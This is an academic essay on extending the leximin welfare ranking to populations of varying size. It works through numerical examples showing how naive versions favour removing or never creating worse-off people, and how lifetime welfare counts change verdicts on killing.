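# Leximin with variable populations and the incentive to remove the worst-off

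## How leximin ranks outcomes for a fixed group of people

Leximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the people in them, giving absolute priority to the worst off. The outcome whose worst-off person has higher welfare is better. If the worst-off people are equally well off, leximin compares the second worst-off, then the third if those are also tied, and so on. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin", where "lexicographic" refers to the way a dictionary orders words, one letter at a time. The rule belongs to social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy that studies how to combine facts about individuals into a ranking for the whole group.

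The economist Amartya Sen formulated leximin in response to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle requires society's basic institutions to promote the interests of the least advantaged. Most writers equate the two principles, but Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out in *Who are the least advantaged?* that Rawls did not. He had in mind a least advantaged group, within which some benefits would be added up, and he conceded that any boundary for the group would be somewhat ad hoc. Their results show that the two principles are closer than this difference suggests. If the group consists of everyone below the average, for instance, the difference principle can never rank an outcome above another whose worst-off person has more.

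### Welfare, the neutral level and the ranked list

Welfare here is a number that measures how well a person's whole life goes for them. The numbers have to be comparable between people, so if one person has 2 and another has 8, the first person's life goes worse. Leximin needs only comparisons of levels, meaning whether one person is worse off than another. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, D’Aspremont and Gevers (1977) distinguish these from comparisons of gains, meaning whether one person would gain more than another would lose.

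In one outcome, (2, 8, 9), person A has welfare 2, B has 8 and C has 9. In another, (3, 4, 5), A has 3, B has 4 and C has 5. Total welfare is 19 in the first and 12 in the second, so a ranking by totals favors the first. The welfare scale can be changed without changing the order of any two levels, for example by turning 2 into 1, 8 into 5.1 and 9 into 5.2 while leaving 3, 4 and 5 as they are. The totals are then 11.3 and 12, so a ranking by totals now favors the second outcome. Leximin favors the second outcome on both scales because it compares the lowest levels first, and A's level in the first outcome remains the lowest of all six.

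The neutral level is a welfare of zero. A life above it is worth living and a life below it is not. *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber 2018) follows this convention, as do most writers on population. The neutral level differs from a critical level, which is the welfare at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse, and which some theories set above zero. A, B and C all have lives worth living. As long as the same people exist in every outcome, the location of zero doesn't affect how leximin ranks them, so adding 100 to every number would leave every ranking unchanged. Zero starts to matter once outcomes differ in who exists, because one then has to ask whether an extra life is good at all.

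The last concept needed is the ranked list, which is an outcome's welfare levels in ascending order. In an example from Endriss's *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2010), three people have welfare levels of 10, 28 and 25, so the ranked list is 10, 25, 28. The list doesn't record who has which level, so leximin treats the outcomes (2, 8, 9) and (9, 2, 8) as equally good, even though moving from the first to the second makes A better off by 7, B worse off by 6 and C worse off by 1. Economists call this property anonymity. "The worst-off" therefore refers to a position, which different people can occupy in different outcomes.

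### Maximin and leximin defined

Take two outcomes, x and y, each containing the same n people. Write x₁ for the lowest welfare level in x, x₂ for the second lowest, and so on up to xₙ. The definitions, in the form Zuber gives them, are these:

- Maximin: x is at least as good as y exactly when x₁ ≥ y₁.
- Leximin: x is better than y exactly when there is some rank r with xᵣ > yᵣ and the two lists agree at every rank below r. The outcomes are equally good exactly when the lists are identical.

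Both rules rank (3, 4, 5) above (2, 8, 9) because A, the worst-off person in both outcomes, has 3 in the first and 2 in the second. B and C each have 4 less in the first outcome, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

Maximin and leximin can differ when two outcomes have the same minimum. Compare (2, 8, 9) with (2, 6, 20). Under maximin they are equally good, since the minimum is 2 in both. Under leximin the first is better, because 8 exceeds 6 at the second rank and the comparison stops there, so C's extra 11 doesn't count. Most theorists regard leximin as the improved version, and a pair from Tungodden and Vallentyne shows why. Two people are better off in (2, 4, 9) than in (2, 3, 3) and nobody is worse off, yet maximin ranks the outcomes as equally good. So maximin, unlike leximin, violates strong Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if someone gains and no one loses.

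Maximin has a second oddity: its ranking can depend on the welfare of someone the choice does not affect. Endriss illustrates this with (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5), which tie under maximin. If the first person's welfare is raised by 10 in both outcomes, they become (11, 7, 8) and (11, 3, 5), and maximin ranks the first outcome higher because its minimum is 7 rather than 3. For a fixed group, leximin's ranking never depends on the welfare levels of people who are equally well off in both outcomes, a property known as separability.

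Leximin is harder to work with because no formula that assigns each outcome a single number can reproduce its ranking, though weighted sums can come close. One such sum multiplies the lowest level by 1, the next by some small number α, and the next by α². With α at 0.5, (2, 8, 9) scores 8.25 and (3, 4, 5) scores 6.25, but leximin ranks (3, 4, 5) higher. With α at 0.1, the scores are 2.89 and 3.45, which matches leximin's order. For any fixed α, though, large enough gains to B and C can still outweigh a loss to A. At 0.1, the outcome (2, 100, 100) scores 13, well above (3, 4, 5). As α shrinks to zero, the rankings these sums give approach leximin, under which no amount of benefit higher up makes up for any loss at the bottom.

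### Hammond Equity, and how it leads to leximin

The standard argument for giving the worse-off such absolute priority starts from a principle about conflicts between two people, which the economist Peter Hammond proposed in 1976. Suppose a worse-off person's welfare rises from a to a′ while a better-off person's falls from b to b′, everyone else's stays the same, and the better-off person remains better off, so that a < a′ < b′ < b. Under this principle, called Hammond Equity, the change is an improvement, no matter how small the gain or how large the loss.

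If A, B and C start at (2, 8, 9), raising A to 3 and lowering C to 4 gives (3, 8, 4). Under Hammond Equity this is an improvement, even though A gains 1 and C loses 5, because C is still better off than A. Raising A from 2 to 2.01 while lowering C from a million to 2.02 would also be an improvement. Under the better-known Pigou–Dalton principle, a transfer counts as an improvement only if the gain equals the loss, as in the move from (2, 8, 9) to (3, 8, 8). Zuber remarks that many consider Hammond Equity too extreme.

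It looks like a principle about pairs. Combined with strong Pareto and anonymity, though, it fixes the ranking of every two outcomes for the whole group. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017), in *Hammond’s Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, prove this in a way that one can follow by hand. One outcome is at least as good as another under leximin, they show, exactly when one can get to it from the other by some sequence of three operations: swapping people's positions, making Hammond transfers, and raising someone's welfare at no one's expense. To get from (2, 8, 9) to (3, 4, 5), two Hammond transfers are enough:

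1. A rises from 2 to 2.5 and B falls from 8 to 4, which gives (2.5, 4, 9).
2. A rises from 2.5 to 3 and C falls from 9 to 5, which gives (3, 4, 5).

Each step is an improvement, so the whole sequence is too. The argument divides A's gain into parts and pairs each part with one person's loss, and there is no limit to the number of parts. If a hundred people stood at 9 instead of two, we could raise A by 0.01 a hundred times, each time bringing a different person down from 9 to 4. Anyone who accepts Hammond Equity for pairs, and accepts that a chain of improvements is an improvement, must therefore accept that one person's gain of 1 outweighs a loss of 5 to each of a hundred others. Hammond (1979) showed more generally, in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, that if welfare levels are comparable and a society settles every two-person conflict by leximin's standard, it must settle all its choices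 that way.

Authors differ over whether a Hammond transfer makes an outcome better or merely no worse. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) calls the weaker reading Hammond Equity and the stricter one Strong Equity. Maximin satisfies the weaker reading but fails the stricter, since a transfer from (2, 5, 20) to (2, 6, 7) leaves the minimum at 2. For leximin the choice hardly matters, because leximin also satisfies strong Pareto. Transfers that make things no worse can raise A to 2.9 instead of 3, and adding the last 0.1 without taking anything from anyone else is then an improvement by strong Pareto.

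D'Aspremont and Gevers derived leximin without assuming any concern for the worse-off at the outset. If only comparisons of welfare levels are meaningful, a conflict in which A gains 1 and C loses 5 cannot be distinguished from one in which A gains a hundredth and C loses nearly a million, because stretching the welfare scale can turn one into the other. A rule that also satisfies separability, strong Pareto and anonymity, and that ranks any two outcomes using only the welfare in those two, must therefore settle all such conflicts the same way. It is leximin if it always favours the worse-off person and leximax if it always favours the better-off person, so a further condition that excludes leximax leaves only leximin. If gains can be compared instead of levels, much the same axioms lead to ranking outcomes by total welfare.

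How much this supports leximin depends on whether there is good reason to ignore information about gains. D'Aspremont and Gevers themselves doubted that there is. They thought that once a planner can compare people at all, comparing only their levels is not really any simpler.

Zuber's own argument assumes less than Hammond Equity. He assumes limited sacrifice: for any given gain to a single worst-off person, there is some smaller loss, possibly tiny, that everyone else should be willing to bear, however many they are. (Someone who ranks by totals would reject this, since enough tiny losses add up to more than the gain.) He also assumes that if a population splits into two subgroups and each is at least as well off in one outcome as in the other, so is the whole population. Suppose the gain is from 2 to 3, the acceptable loss is 0.1, and we want to compare (2, 9, 9) with (3, 3, 3). In sixty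 copies of the group, we can raise the sixty people at 2 to 3, one at a time, and lower each of the 120 people who started at 9 by 0.1 at each step. After sixty steps, those 120 people are also at 3. Each step is acceptable by limited sacrifice, with the subgroup assumption covering the people whose welfare doesn't change, and what holds for sixty copies holds for one. The same reasoning works for losses of any size. If we also assume that an outcome in which everyone is better off is better, the outcome with the higher minimum always ranks higher. Adding continuity, which rules out jumps in the ranking when welfare changes very slightly, gives exactly maximin. Leximin is not continuous, since it ranks (2, 3, 3) below (2, 8, 9) but would rank it above if its lowest level rose by any amount.

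### The same people in every outcome

All these arguments compare lists of equal length. Tungodden and Vallentyne explicitly assume a fixed population and leave aside the variable case, which they call much more complex. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) derives leximin from a different set of axioms and calls it "the same-population leximin rule". Hammond Equity and strong Pareto both match each person's welfare in one outcome with the same person's welfare in the other. If A exists in only one outcome, A's welfare of 2 has no match in the other.

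A ranking for fixed groups therefore doesn't settle how to rank groups of different sizes. Greaves illustrates this in *Population axiology* with total and average welfare, which always agree when the number of people is the same but can disagree when it differs. Two ideas from the literature on population axiology serve as tests for any proposed extension of leximin.

The Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named in 1984, is the claim that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Most theorists want to avoid this conclusion, but ranking by total welfare implies it. Ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total of one trillion, and slightly more than a trillion people at level 1 have a larger total.

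The Mere Addition principle holds that adding a life worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. Suppose B and C exist alone, at (8, 9), and A is added at 2. A's life is worth living and B and C lose nothing, so Mere Addition implies that (2, 8, 9) is not worse than (8, 9), but the simplest extension of leximin ranks it lower. Greaves observes that many people are willing on reflection to give up the principle, but also that it is puzzling how adding a person who is glad to be alive and harms nobody could make the world worse.

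The two tests conflict sharply under leximin. If (2, 8, 9) is at least as good as (8, 9), then (3, 3, 3) is better than (8, 9), because leximin ranks (3, 3, 3) above (2, 8, 9), which has the same number of people but a lower minimum. The same reasoning applies at any scale. If adding one person at 0.1 to ten billion people at 100 doesn't make the outcome worse, then giving everyone in the enlarged population 0.2 is better than the original ten billion excellent lives. This result is harsher than Parfit's because it requires only one extra person, while his required a much larger population. An extension of leximin that ranks all outcomes consistently and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must therefore count adding some lives worth living as making things worse.

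## Why naive leximin favours a smaller group

The simplest way to compare groups of different sizes is to compare their worst-off members, as we do for groups of the same size, and ignore the difference in size. Bossert (1990) gave a maximin rule of this kind an axiomatic basis in *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size*. Under such a rule, (8, 9) is better than (2, 8, 9) because 8 exceeds 2, and (9) is better than (8, 9) because 9 exceeds 8.

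Bossert derives the rule from several standard principles for fixed groups and a single axiom about adding one person to a given society. To see how one such axiom can be enough, suppose that adding a person at the level of the current worst-off makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Then (8, 9) is exactly as good as (8, 8, 9), which has the same number of people as (2, 8, 9). Ordinary maximin ranks (8, 8, 9) above (2, 8, 9), so (8, 9) is also better than (2, 8, 9). Such additions can bring any two groups to the same size without changing either group's minimum, so the minimum decides every comparison.

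*Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018) describes a large class of rankings. Each first reduces a group's welfare levels to one representative level, the level that would make the outcome equally good if everyone had it, and then combines that level with the number of people. The representative level is the minimum for maximin and the average for utilitarianism. Bossert's rule ignores the number of people, so it is the maximin counterpart of average utilitarianism rather than total utilitarianism.

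Ignoring group size is an extra assumption that the arguments for leximin in a fixed group do not support. For instance, the axioms in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* are compatible with any ranking of groups of different sizes, or with not ranking them at all.

### Removing people one at a time

Naive leximin compares two ranked lists from the bottom up, whatever their lengths. Zuber traces it to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who had earlier pointed out that the usual definition of leximin leaves unclear how to compare groups of different sizes.

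If A, B and C have welfare levels (2, 8, 9), removing A leaves (8, 9), which ranks higher because its lowest entry is 8 rather than 2. Removing B as well leaves (9), which ranks higher still. Removing someone other than the worst-off can also raise the ranking. If only B is removed, the list is (2, 9). The lowest entries tie at 2, and the second-lowest is now 9 rather than 8, so naive leximin ranks (2, 9) above (2, 8, 9), even though B's life was good and A gains nothing from B's absence. Bossert's maximin ranks these two lists as equally good, so in this respect leximin counts more strongly against extra people than maximin does.

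Under naive leximin, removing anyone who is worse off than the best-off person makes an outcome better. To prove this, take a list x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and remove the person at rank r, where xᵣ < xₙ.

1. The entries below rank r stay as they were.
2. Everyone above rank r moves down one place, so rank r now holds xᵣ₊₁, the next rank holds xᵣ₊₂, and so on up to rank n − 1, which holds xₙ. No entry is lower than before.
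3. At least one entry is higher, since otherwise xᵣ, xᵣ₊₁ and all the rest up to xₙ would be equal.
4. The lowest rank at which the entry is higher decides the comparison, and it decides in favour of the smaller group.

Repeating the step removes everyone below the top level. Since each removal is an improvement, a population of only the best-off people is better than the original one. Zuber notes that, even without removals, any population is worse than a single individual whose welfare exceeds that population's minimum. For example, one person at 9 ranks above a population of ten billion in which one person has 8.9 and everyone else has 1,000, because leximin compares the worst-off first and 9 is higher than 8.9.

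Removal also competes with helping. Raising A from 2 to 7 gives (7, 8, 9), which improves on (2, 8, 9) but ranks below (8, 9). Raising A all the way to 8.9 gives (8, 8.9, 9), and this still ranks below (8, 9), because 8.9 is less than 9 at the second rank. Naive leximin thus ranks A's absence above any help that leaves A worse off than C. (Whether killing A would count as removal depends on whom the list includes, which is the subject of the next section.)

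### When the shorter list runs out

Naive leximin needs a tie rule for cases where one list runs out before the two differ. For example, (8, 9) and (8, 9, 10) agree at the two lowest ranks, and (8, 9) has no third entry to compare with the 10. Treating the two outcomes as equally good would be inconsistent. By the same reasoning, (8, 9) would be as good as (8, 9, 12), so (8, 9, 10) and (8, 9, 12) would be equally good, but ordinary leximin ranks (8, 9, 12) higher.

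If the shorter list wins, every extra person makes things worse, however good their life. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, call such a ranking strongly anti-natalist. If the longer list wins, adding someone at or above the top level is always an improvement, even when their life is not worth living. For example, adding a third person at −3 to two people at −5 and −4 would make things better. Blackorby and colleagues found the same two unattractive options when they tried to extend a quite different family of rankings, based on incomes, to populations of varying size.

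A more moderate tie rule compares the extra person with the neutral level, as if the shorter list continued with zeros. Adding someone at 10 to (8, 9) is then an improvement, and adding someone at −3 to (−5, −4) makes things worse. This rule is consistent and seems clearly preferable, but it matters only when the added person would be at least as well off as everyone else. The proof about removal holds under every tie rule, because the comparison it uses is decided before the shorter list ends.

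Copying both groups until they are the same size also prevents the lists from running out. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2009), in *Universal Social Orderings*, call the resulting rule relative leximin. Three copies of (8, 9) give (8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9), and two copies of (8, 9, 10) give (8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10). The group (8, 9, 10) is better because its list has 9 at the third rank, where the other has 8. The key axiom is that copying a whole population leaves its value unchanged.

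Relative leximin weakens the incentive to remove people. It ranks (2, 8, 9) above (2, 9) because B's presence reduces the share of people at the bottom, so it gives no reason to remove B while A is there. It still favours removing A, which changes (2, 8, 9) to (8, 9). When both are replicated to six people, this is a change from (2, 2, 8, 8, 9, 9) to (8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9). Once A is gone, B is the worst off, and (9) ranks above (8, 9) for the same reason.

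Fleurbaey and Tadenuma take the idea of ignoring size from Amartya Sen's work on comparing living standards between countries. They say it would be strange to consider Luxembourg less well-off than China just because of its size. But they accept that one might favour larger numbers, when welfare is high enough, in choosing the best size for the world's population. Comparing living standards does seem different from choosing a population size, since ranking Luxembourg above China doesn't imply that the world would be better without the people of China. Likewise, one can agree that a group at (8, 9) is doing better than a group at (2, 8, 9) but deny that it would be better if A had never lived.

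### An outcome with nobody in it

If removing people keeps improving an outcome, one has to ask whether removing the last person would improve it too. An empty population has no lowest welfare level, so maximin cannot compare it with other outcomes. Zuber avoids this problem by allowing only non-empty populations, as do Fleurbaey and Tadenuma. Blackorby and colleagues remark that including an alternative with nobody alive would not change their results, but it makes a large difference for naive leximin.

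Mathematicians often set the minimum over an empty set to plus infinity. This keeps the minimum of two combined groups equal to the smaller of their two minimums, even when one group is empty. Under this convention, extinction is better than any population, including ten billion people at 100. The tie rule on which the shorter list wins has the same consequence, since the empty list runs out immediately against every other list. If the longer list wins instead, extinction is worse than any other outcome, even a world in which everyone is in agony.

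Setting the minimum of an empty population to zero looks more sensible, because zero is the neutral level and a world without people contains nothing good or bad for anyone. A single person at 0.1 is then better than nobody, so the sequence from (2, 8, 9) to (8, 9) to (9) stops improving at one person. But an empty population is now better than any population that includes a life below neutral, such as ten billion people at 100 and one person at −0.1. Total utilitarianism also gives an empty population a value of zero, but it gives those ten billion and one people a value of almost one trillion. Presumably at least one life in human history has been below neutral, in which case maximin with this convention implies that it would have been better if nobody had ever lived.

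### Why absence counts as a gain

In a fixed group, a higher minimum always means that the person who was worst off has gained, because everyone in the group has at least the new minimum. This makes it reasonable to describe maximin as giving priority to the worst-off. But if the worst-off person can be missing from one of the outcomes, the minimum can rise without anyone gaining. Removing the person at level 2 from (2, 8, 9) raises the minimum from 2 to 8, although the other two people stay at 8 and 9.

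Naive leximin favours the smaller group because it assumes that an absent person contributes nothing to the comparison. In a sum, this assumption is neutral, because contributing nothing is the same as contributing zero, the neutral level. But leximin compares the lowest entries first, and adding a person can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Naive leximin therefore treats absence as better than any level that would be the minimum. If the shorter list wins ties, its rankings are exactly those one would get by adding imaginary, infinitely well-off people to the smaller group until the groups are the same size. For example, comparing (8, 9) with (2, 8, 9) amounts to comparing (8, 9, ∞) with (2, 8, 9).

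Softening leximin into a weighted sum doesn't reliably avoid the problem. Take the sums described earlier, with α at 0.5. One person at 9 scores 9, and adding someone at 8 raises the score to 12.5, so the addition is an improvement. But a million people at 9 score almost 18, because the weights sum to nearly 2. If someone at 8 joins them, the score falls to about 17 (8 plus half of almost 18), so the same addition makes things worse.

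*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves more generally that, against a large enough background population, a rule with weights that shrink in this way approaches leximin with the missing people filled in at the highest level in the background. Adding anyone below that level will then often make things worse, as will adding one person slightly below it along with any number of people above it. The paper calls this second implication the "Snobbish Conclusion".

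### Total and average welfare on the same numbers

Total welfare is 19 in (2, 8, 9), 17 in (8, 9) and 9 in (9), so total utilitarianism ranks the three outcomes in the opposite order from naive leximin. Average welfare is about 6.3, 8.5 and 9, which gives the same order as naive leximin. Average utilitarianism and naive leximin diverge over people who are neither the worst off nor the best off, as one can see by adding a third person to (8, 9):

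| Level of the added person | Total welfare | Average welfare | Bossert's maximin | Naive leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| 2 | better | worse | worse | worse |
| 8.2 | better | worse | equally good | worse |
| 8.8 | better | better | equally good | worse |
| 10 | better | better | equally good | depends on the tie rule |

Average utilitarianism ranks a population lower when someone below the average is added. Naive leximin does so whenever the added person is worse off than the best-off existing person. Bossert's maximin ranks the population lower only if the addition lowers the minimum, but it never ranks it higher for an addition.

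Of these measures, only total welfare uses zero as the threshold for whether adding a life makes things better or worse. Blackorby and colleagues point out that the average view's critical level is the existing average, so if that average is low enough, adding a life not worth living counts as good. With one person at −10, adding another at −5 raises the average to −7.5. Bossert's maximin ranks the same addition as neither better nor worse, since the minimum stays at −10. It therefore violates what Zuber calls the negative mere addition principle, on which adding someone with a life below neutral to an otherwise unaffected population always makes things worse. Naive leximin satisfies that principle if ties go to the shorter list or if the tie rule uses zero, but not if ties go to the longer list.

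### Objections from Arrhenius and Subramanian

Arrhenius's main objection to maximin and leximin is that they give unlimited priority to one person. He proposes a condition to limit that priority. For some number n, an outcome with n people at very high welfare and one person at a given level should be at least as good as an outcome with n people whose lives are barely worth living and one person slightly above the given level. This should hold whatever the given level is and whoever else exists. Leximin violates the condition however large n is.

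Arrhenius also describes a more extreme case, which compares two populations of the same size. In the first, a very large number of people have blissful lives and one person suffers terrible pain. In the second, everyone suffers terrible pain, though slightly less than that one person does. Maximin and leximin both rank the second higher, which he calls "a dictatorship of the worst-off".

Together with the assumption that comparisons are transitive, his condition implies that enough very good lives can make up for a given number of very bad ones, even when the alternative is that everyone has a life slightly worth living. Some people find this unacceptable, and for them leximin's priority for the worst-off may be part of its appeal. Arrhenius thinks the implication is tolerable. He cites the philosopher Alastair Norcross's observation that most of us accept higher speed limits, which kill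 some people and save many others a little time. But he finds it hard to believe that no number of great losses could outweigh a slight gain for one person.

His case compares populations of equal size, so a repair that only changes how leximin compares groups of different sizes can't answer it. Naive leximin also implies that one person existing alone at −49.9 is better than a population containing ten billion blissful lives and the person in terrible pain at −50.

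Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two "Despotic" Conclusions in Population Ethics*, compares two possible additions to a population whose existing members are unaffected either way. The first adds several people, all with very high welfare except for one, whose life is decent but less good. The second adds a single person who is slightly better off than the worst-off person in the first group. The Despotism of the Worst-Off Conclusion, as Subramanian calls it, is that the second addition is better. Everyone in the example is above the critical level, so one can't defend this conclusion as a safeguard against misery.

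Subramanian reaches this conclusion through critical-level generalised utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's welfare exceeds a critical level after a transformation that reflects aversion to inequality. He considers people at 10,001 times the critical level and people at 1.1 times it. With no aversion to inequality, one of the very well-off people counts for as much as 100,000 of the others. With more aversion, the figure drops to 11, and it approaches one as aversion increases without limit, so the larger group always takes priority. Subramanian identifies this limit with maximin and infers the despotic conclusion from it.

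That last step looks mistaken. The limit agrees with maximin for groups of equal size, but the formula still adds up contributions from everyone above the critical level. For example, with a critical level of 1, we could add either ten people, one at 1.1 and nine at 10, or a single person at 1.2. The nine people at 10 contribute more than the person at 1.2 at any degree of aversion, so the formula never favours adding the single person.

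The objection applies to naive leximin, which prefers the single person regardless of who else exists. Bossert's maximin prefers the single person only when the worst-off member of the larger addition would also be the worst-off person overall. If someone in the existing population is worse off than everyone in both additions, maximin ranks the two additions equally.

Asheim and Zuber call a preference for a very small population with high welfare the "reversed repugnant conclusion", and they connect it with the priority for a single worst-off person that Arrhenius objects to. Average utilitarianism has a similar preference for small populations, since it ranks one person at welfare 9 above ten billion at 8.9. The objection to ignoring population size therefore applies to both views, but under leximin, gains to better-off people also cannot make up for a loss to the worst-off.

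### The case for avoiding very low lives

According to a result in the previous section, any consistent extension of leximin that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must count adding some worthwhile lives as making things worse. A defender of naive leximin can argue that if some additions must count as bad, lives far below everyone else's are natural candidates. Subramanian quotes Stuart Armstrong asking whether it is good to create a large, permanent underclass whose lives are far more limited and miserable than all others but still just worth living. Many people would say that it isn't. Zuber also notes that adding a badly-off person to a population that is otherwise doing well may increase inequality.

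Naive leximin also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, Arrhenius's name for the claim that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism implies this when its critical level is above zero, because many lives with positive welfare slightly below that level can add up to a larger loss than a few bad lives. Naive leximin doesn't add up losses, and it always ranks adding people with positive welfare above adding people with negative welfare.

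This is a reasonable defence of ranking (8, 9) above (2, 8, 9). It is much less persuasive for ranking (8, 9) above (8, 8.9, 9), where the added person is better off than B and almost level with C. "Far below" refers to a distance, and if only comparisons of levels are meaningful, as d'Aspremont and Gevers assumed in deriving leximin, we cannot say that the gap between 2 and 8 is larger than the gap between 7.999 and 8. A defender who appeals to the size of the gap needs information that their argument for leximin excludes. If the problem with A's life is that it falls so far below the others, raising A to 8.9 should solve it, but naive leximin would still rank (8, 9) higher.

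## Ending a life and preventing a life

Whether killing the worst-off person raises the minimum depends on who is counted. A snapshot count includes only the people alive at a given moment, so it leaves out the dead. A lifetime count includes everyone who ever lives, each with the welfare of their whole life. Someone who dies early is still counted, with the welfare of a shorter life.

Suppose Dora's lifetime welfare will be 35 if she lives out her life and 20 if someone kills her now, while two other people have 60 and 70 either way. A snapshot count the day after the killing gives (60, 70) instead of (35, 60, 70). The minimum rises from 35 to 60, so naive leximin ranks the killing as an improvement. A lifetime count still includes Dora, so it gives (20, 60, 70) instead of (35, 60, 70). The minimum falls from 35 to 20, so leximin ranks the killing as a change for the worse.

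A snapshot could also record people's current welfare instead of their lifetime welfare. The lowest entry might then belong to the person with a lifetime welfare of 70, because she is having a bad month, and killing her would raise the minimum.

### Snapshot counts in practice

Economists routinely use snapshot counts. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that the standard measures of poverty fall when a poor person dies. They propose that anyone who dies early stay in the count until they would have reached a normal lifespan of, say, 80 years. Imagine a village that always has one poor and one rich person. The poor live for 40 years and the rich for 80, and a new person replaces each one who dies. In a snapshot, half the village is poor. The corrected count also includes the last poor person to die, who would still be alive with a normal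 lifespan, so two people out of three are poor.

In principle, Kanbur and Mukherjee would assign a person who has died the income he would have today if he had lived, so his death no longer reduces measured poverty. Counting welfare over whole lifetimes goes further, because losing good years then counts as a loss to the person who dies. *Fair retirement under risky lifetime*, a 2016 article, applies maximin to the lifetime welfare people actually end up with, and finds that consumption should generally fall with age and that people should retire later. This makes sense if nobody knows in advance who will die young, because short lives can then be improved only by giving everyone more in their early years.

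Average utilitarianism has the same problem when it is applied to a single period. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) notes that it then recommends painlessly killing anyone whose welfare is below average, as long as this affects nobody else. When applied to whole lives, it doesn't recommend killing people whose remaining years would be good, because killing them lowers their lifetime welfare without changing the number of people who ever live.

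### What a lifetime count protects

Under a lifetime count, if Dora's remaining years would be good for her and her death affects nobody else, leximin always ranks her death as worse than her survival. This follows from strong Pareto, since she loses and nobody gains. Maximin violates strong Pareto, so it can rank a killing as no worse than letting the person live. For example, if killing someone lowers her lifetime total from 70 to 50, maximin ranks the outcome as no worse because the minimum stays at 35.

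Applying leximin to lifetime welfare removes the advantage of making badly-off people disappear, but it can still favour killing one person to benefit others. In a well-known case, a doctor can save five patients by killing a healthy person and transplanting his organs. Suppose the patients will have lifetime welfare of 30 if they die now and 50 if they get the organs. If killing the healthy person would leave him with a lifetime welfare of 25, leximin ranks the killing as worse, no matter how many patients it would save. If he is older and would have 40 when killed, leximin ranks it as better, even if it would save only one patient.

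The verdict on Dora also changes if her remaining years would be bad. Suppose they would be worth −10, perhaps because of a painful illness, so her lifetime welfare is 20 if she dies now and 10 if she lives. Her early death raises the lifetime minimum from 10 to 20. It is better under any ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, including total utilitarianism, because Dora gains and nobody loses. Unlike total utilitarianism, leximin would still rank her early death as better if it reduced the other two people's lifetime welfare from 60 and 70 to 25 and 30.

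Whether ending Dora's life makes things worse depends on whether her remaining years would be good or bad, not on how her life has gone so far. Suppose her life up to now has a welfare of −50 and her remaining years are worth 5. She will have −45 if she lives and −50 if she dies. Her life as a whole is not worth living in either case, but ending it still makes things worse. On a snapshot count, her death is an improvement if she is the worst-off person alive.

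Many people would object that killing Dora violates her rights, or that nobody may end her life without her consent. A welfare ranking does not take these objections into account, because the list (20, 60, 70) is the same whether she refuses treatment, asks for a lethal drug or is killed against her will. One can therefore accept that her early death is the better outcome and still deny that anyone may bring it about. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, similarly separate ranking from choice when maximising welfare would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They keep the ranking but rule out choices that push the present generation's welfare below a floor. A ban on killing without consent could also restrict choices without changing the ranking.

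Whether Dora's remaining years really are worth −10 is a separate question about the numbers that go into the ranking. Her wish to go on living may also affect those numbers, if getting what one wants is part of welfare.

### People who never live

A lifetime count does nothing for someone who never comes into existence, since there is no life for it to include. If Dora's parents decide not to have her, both counts give (60, 70):

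| | Snapshot count | Lifetime count |
|---|---|---|
| Dora lives her life out | (35, 60, 70) | (35, 60, 70) |
| Dora dies early | (60, 70) | (20, 60, 70) |
| Dora never lives | (60, 70) | (60, 70) |

With a snapshot count, naive leximin treats ending Dora's life the same as preventing it. With a lifetime count, it ranks her never living first, her full life second and her early death last. This removes the incentive to kill her but leaves the incentive not to create her, even though her life would be well worth living.

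Other theories also treat ending a life and preventing one differently. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, give an example using critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 2. One person's lifetime welfare is 4, 2 above that level, and another's is 1, 1 below it, so the total is 2 − 1 = 1. If ending the second person's life would reduce her lifetime welfare to 0, doing so would lower the total to 0, so it is better to let her live. If she had never existed, the total would be 2, so it would have been better not to create her.

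They defend this difference by arguing that a person who exists has full moral standing and can gain or lose, while someone who never exists can do neither. This explains why failing to create Dora doesn't wrong her, but not why creating her would make things worse, since her life harms nobody. A view that counts only people who exist either way would rank the two outcomes as equally good.

Naive leximin also has an odd implication about very short lives. Suppose Dora dies earlier and earlier, so that her lifetime welfare falls from 20 to 2, and then to almost 0 if she dies an hour after birth. Each earlier death makes the list of lifetime welfare levels worse, but if she never exists, the list becomes (60, 70), which is better than any of the others. Total utilitarianism has no such jump, because a life with zero welfare adds the same amount as no life. Critical-level utilitarianism has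 a small jump, equal to the critical level. Under naive leximin, the value of ending a pregnancy therefore depends heavily on when a person begins to exist. It is an improvement if it prevents Dora's existence and a serious loss if it cuts her life short, and leximin does not determine which of these it does.

### Independence of the Utilities of the Dead

A lifetime count includes everyone who has ever lived, which raises the question of whether choices made now should depend on how well ancient people's lives went. Kanbur and Mukherjee ask something similar about poverty in the Middle Ages, which they exclude with a cutoff at a normal lifespan. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson keep the dead in the count but require that the welfare of the dead make no difference. This axiom, Independence of the Utilities of the Dead, is part of a framework they developed in 1995 for comparing whole histories.

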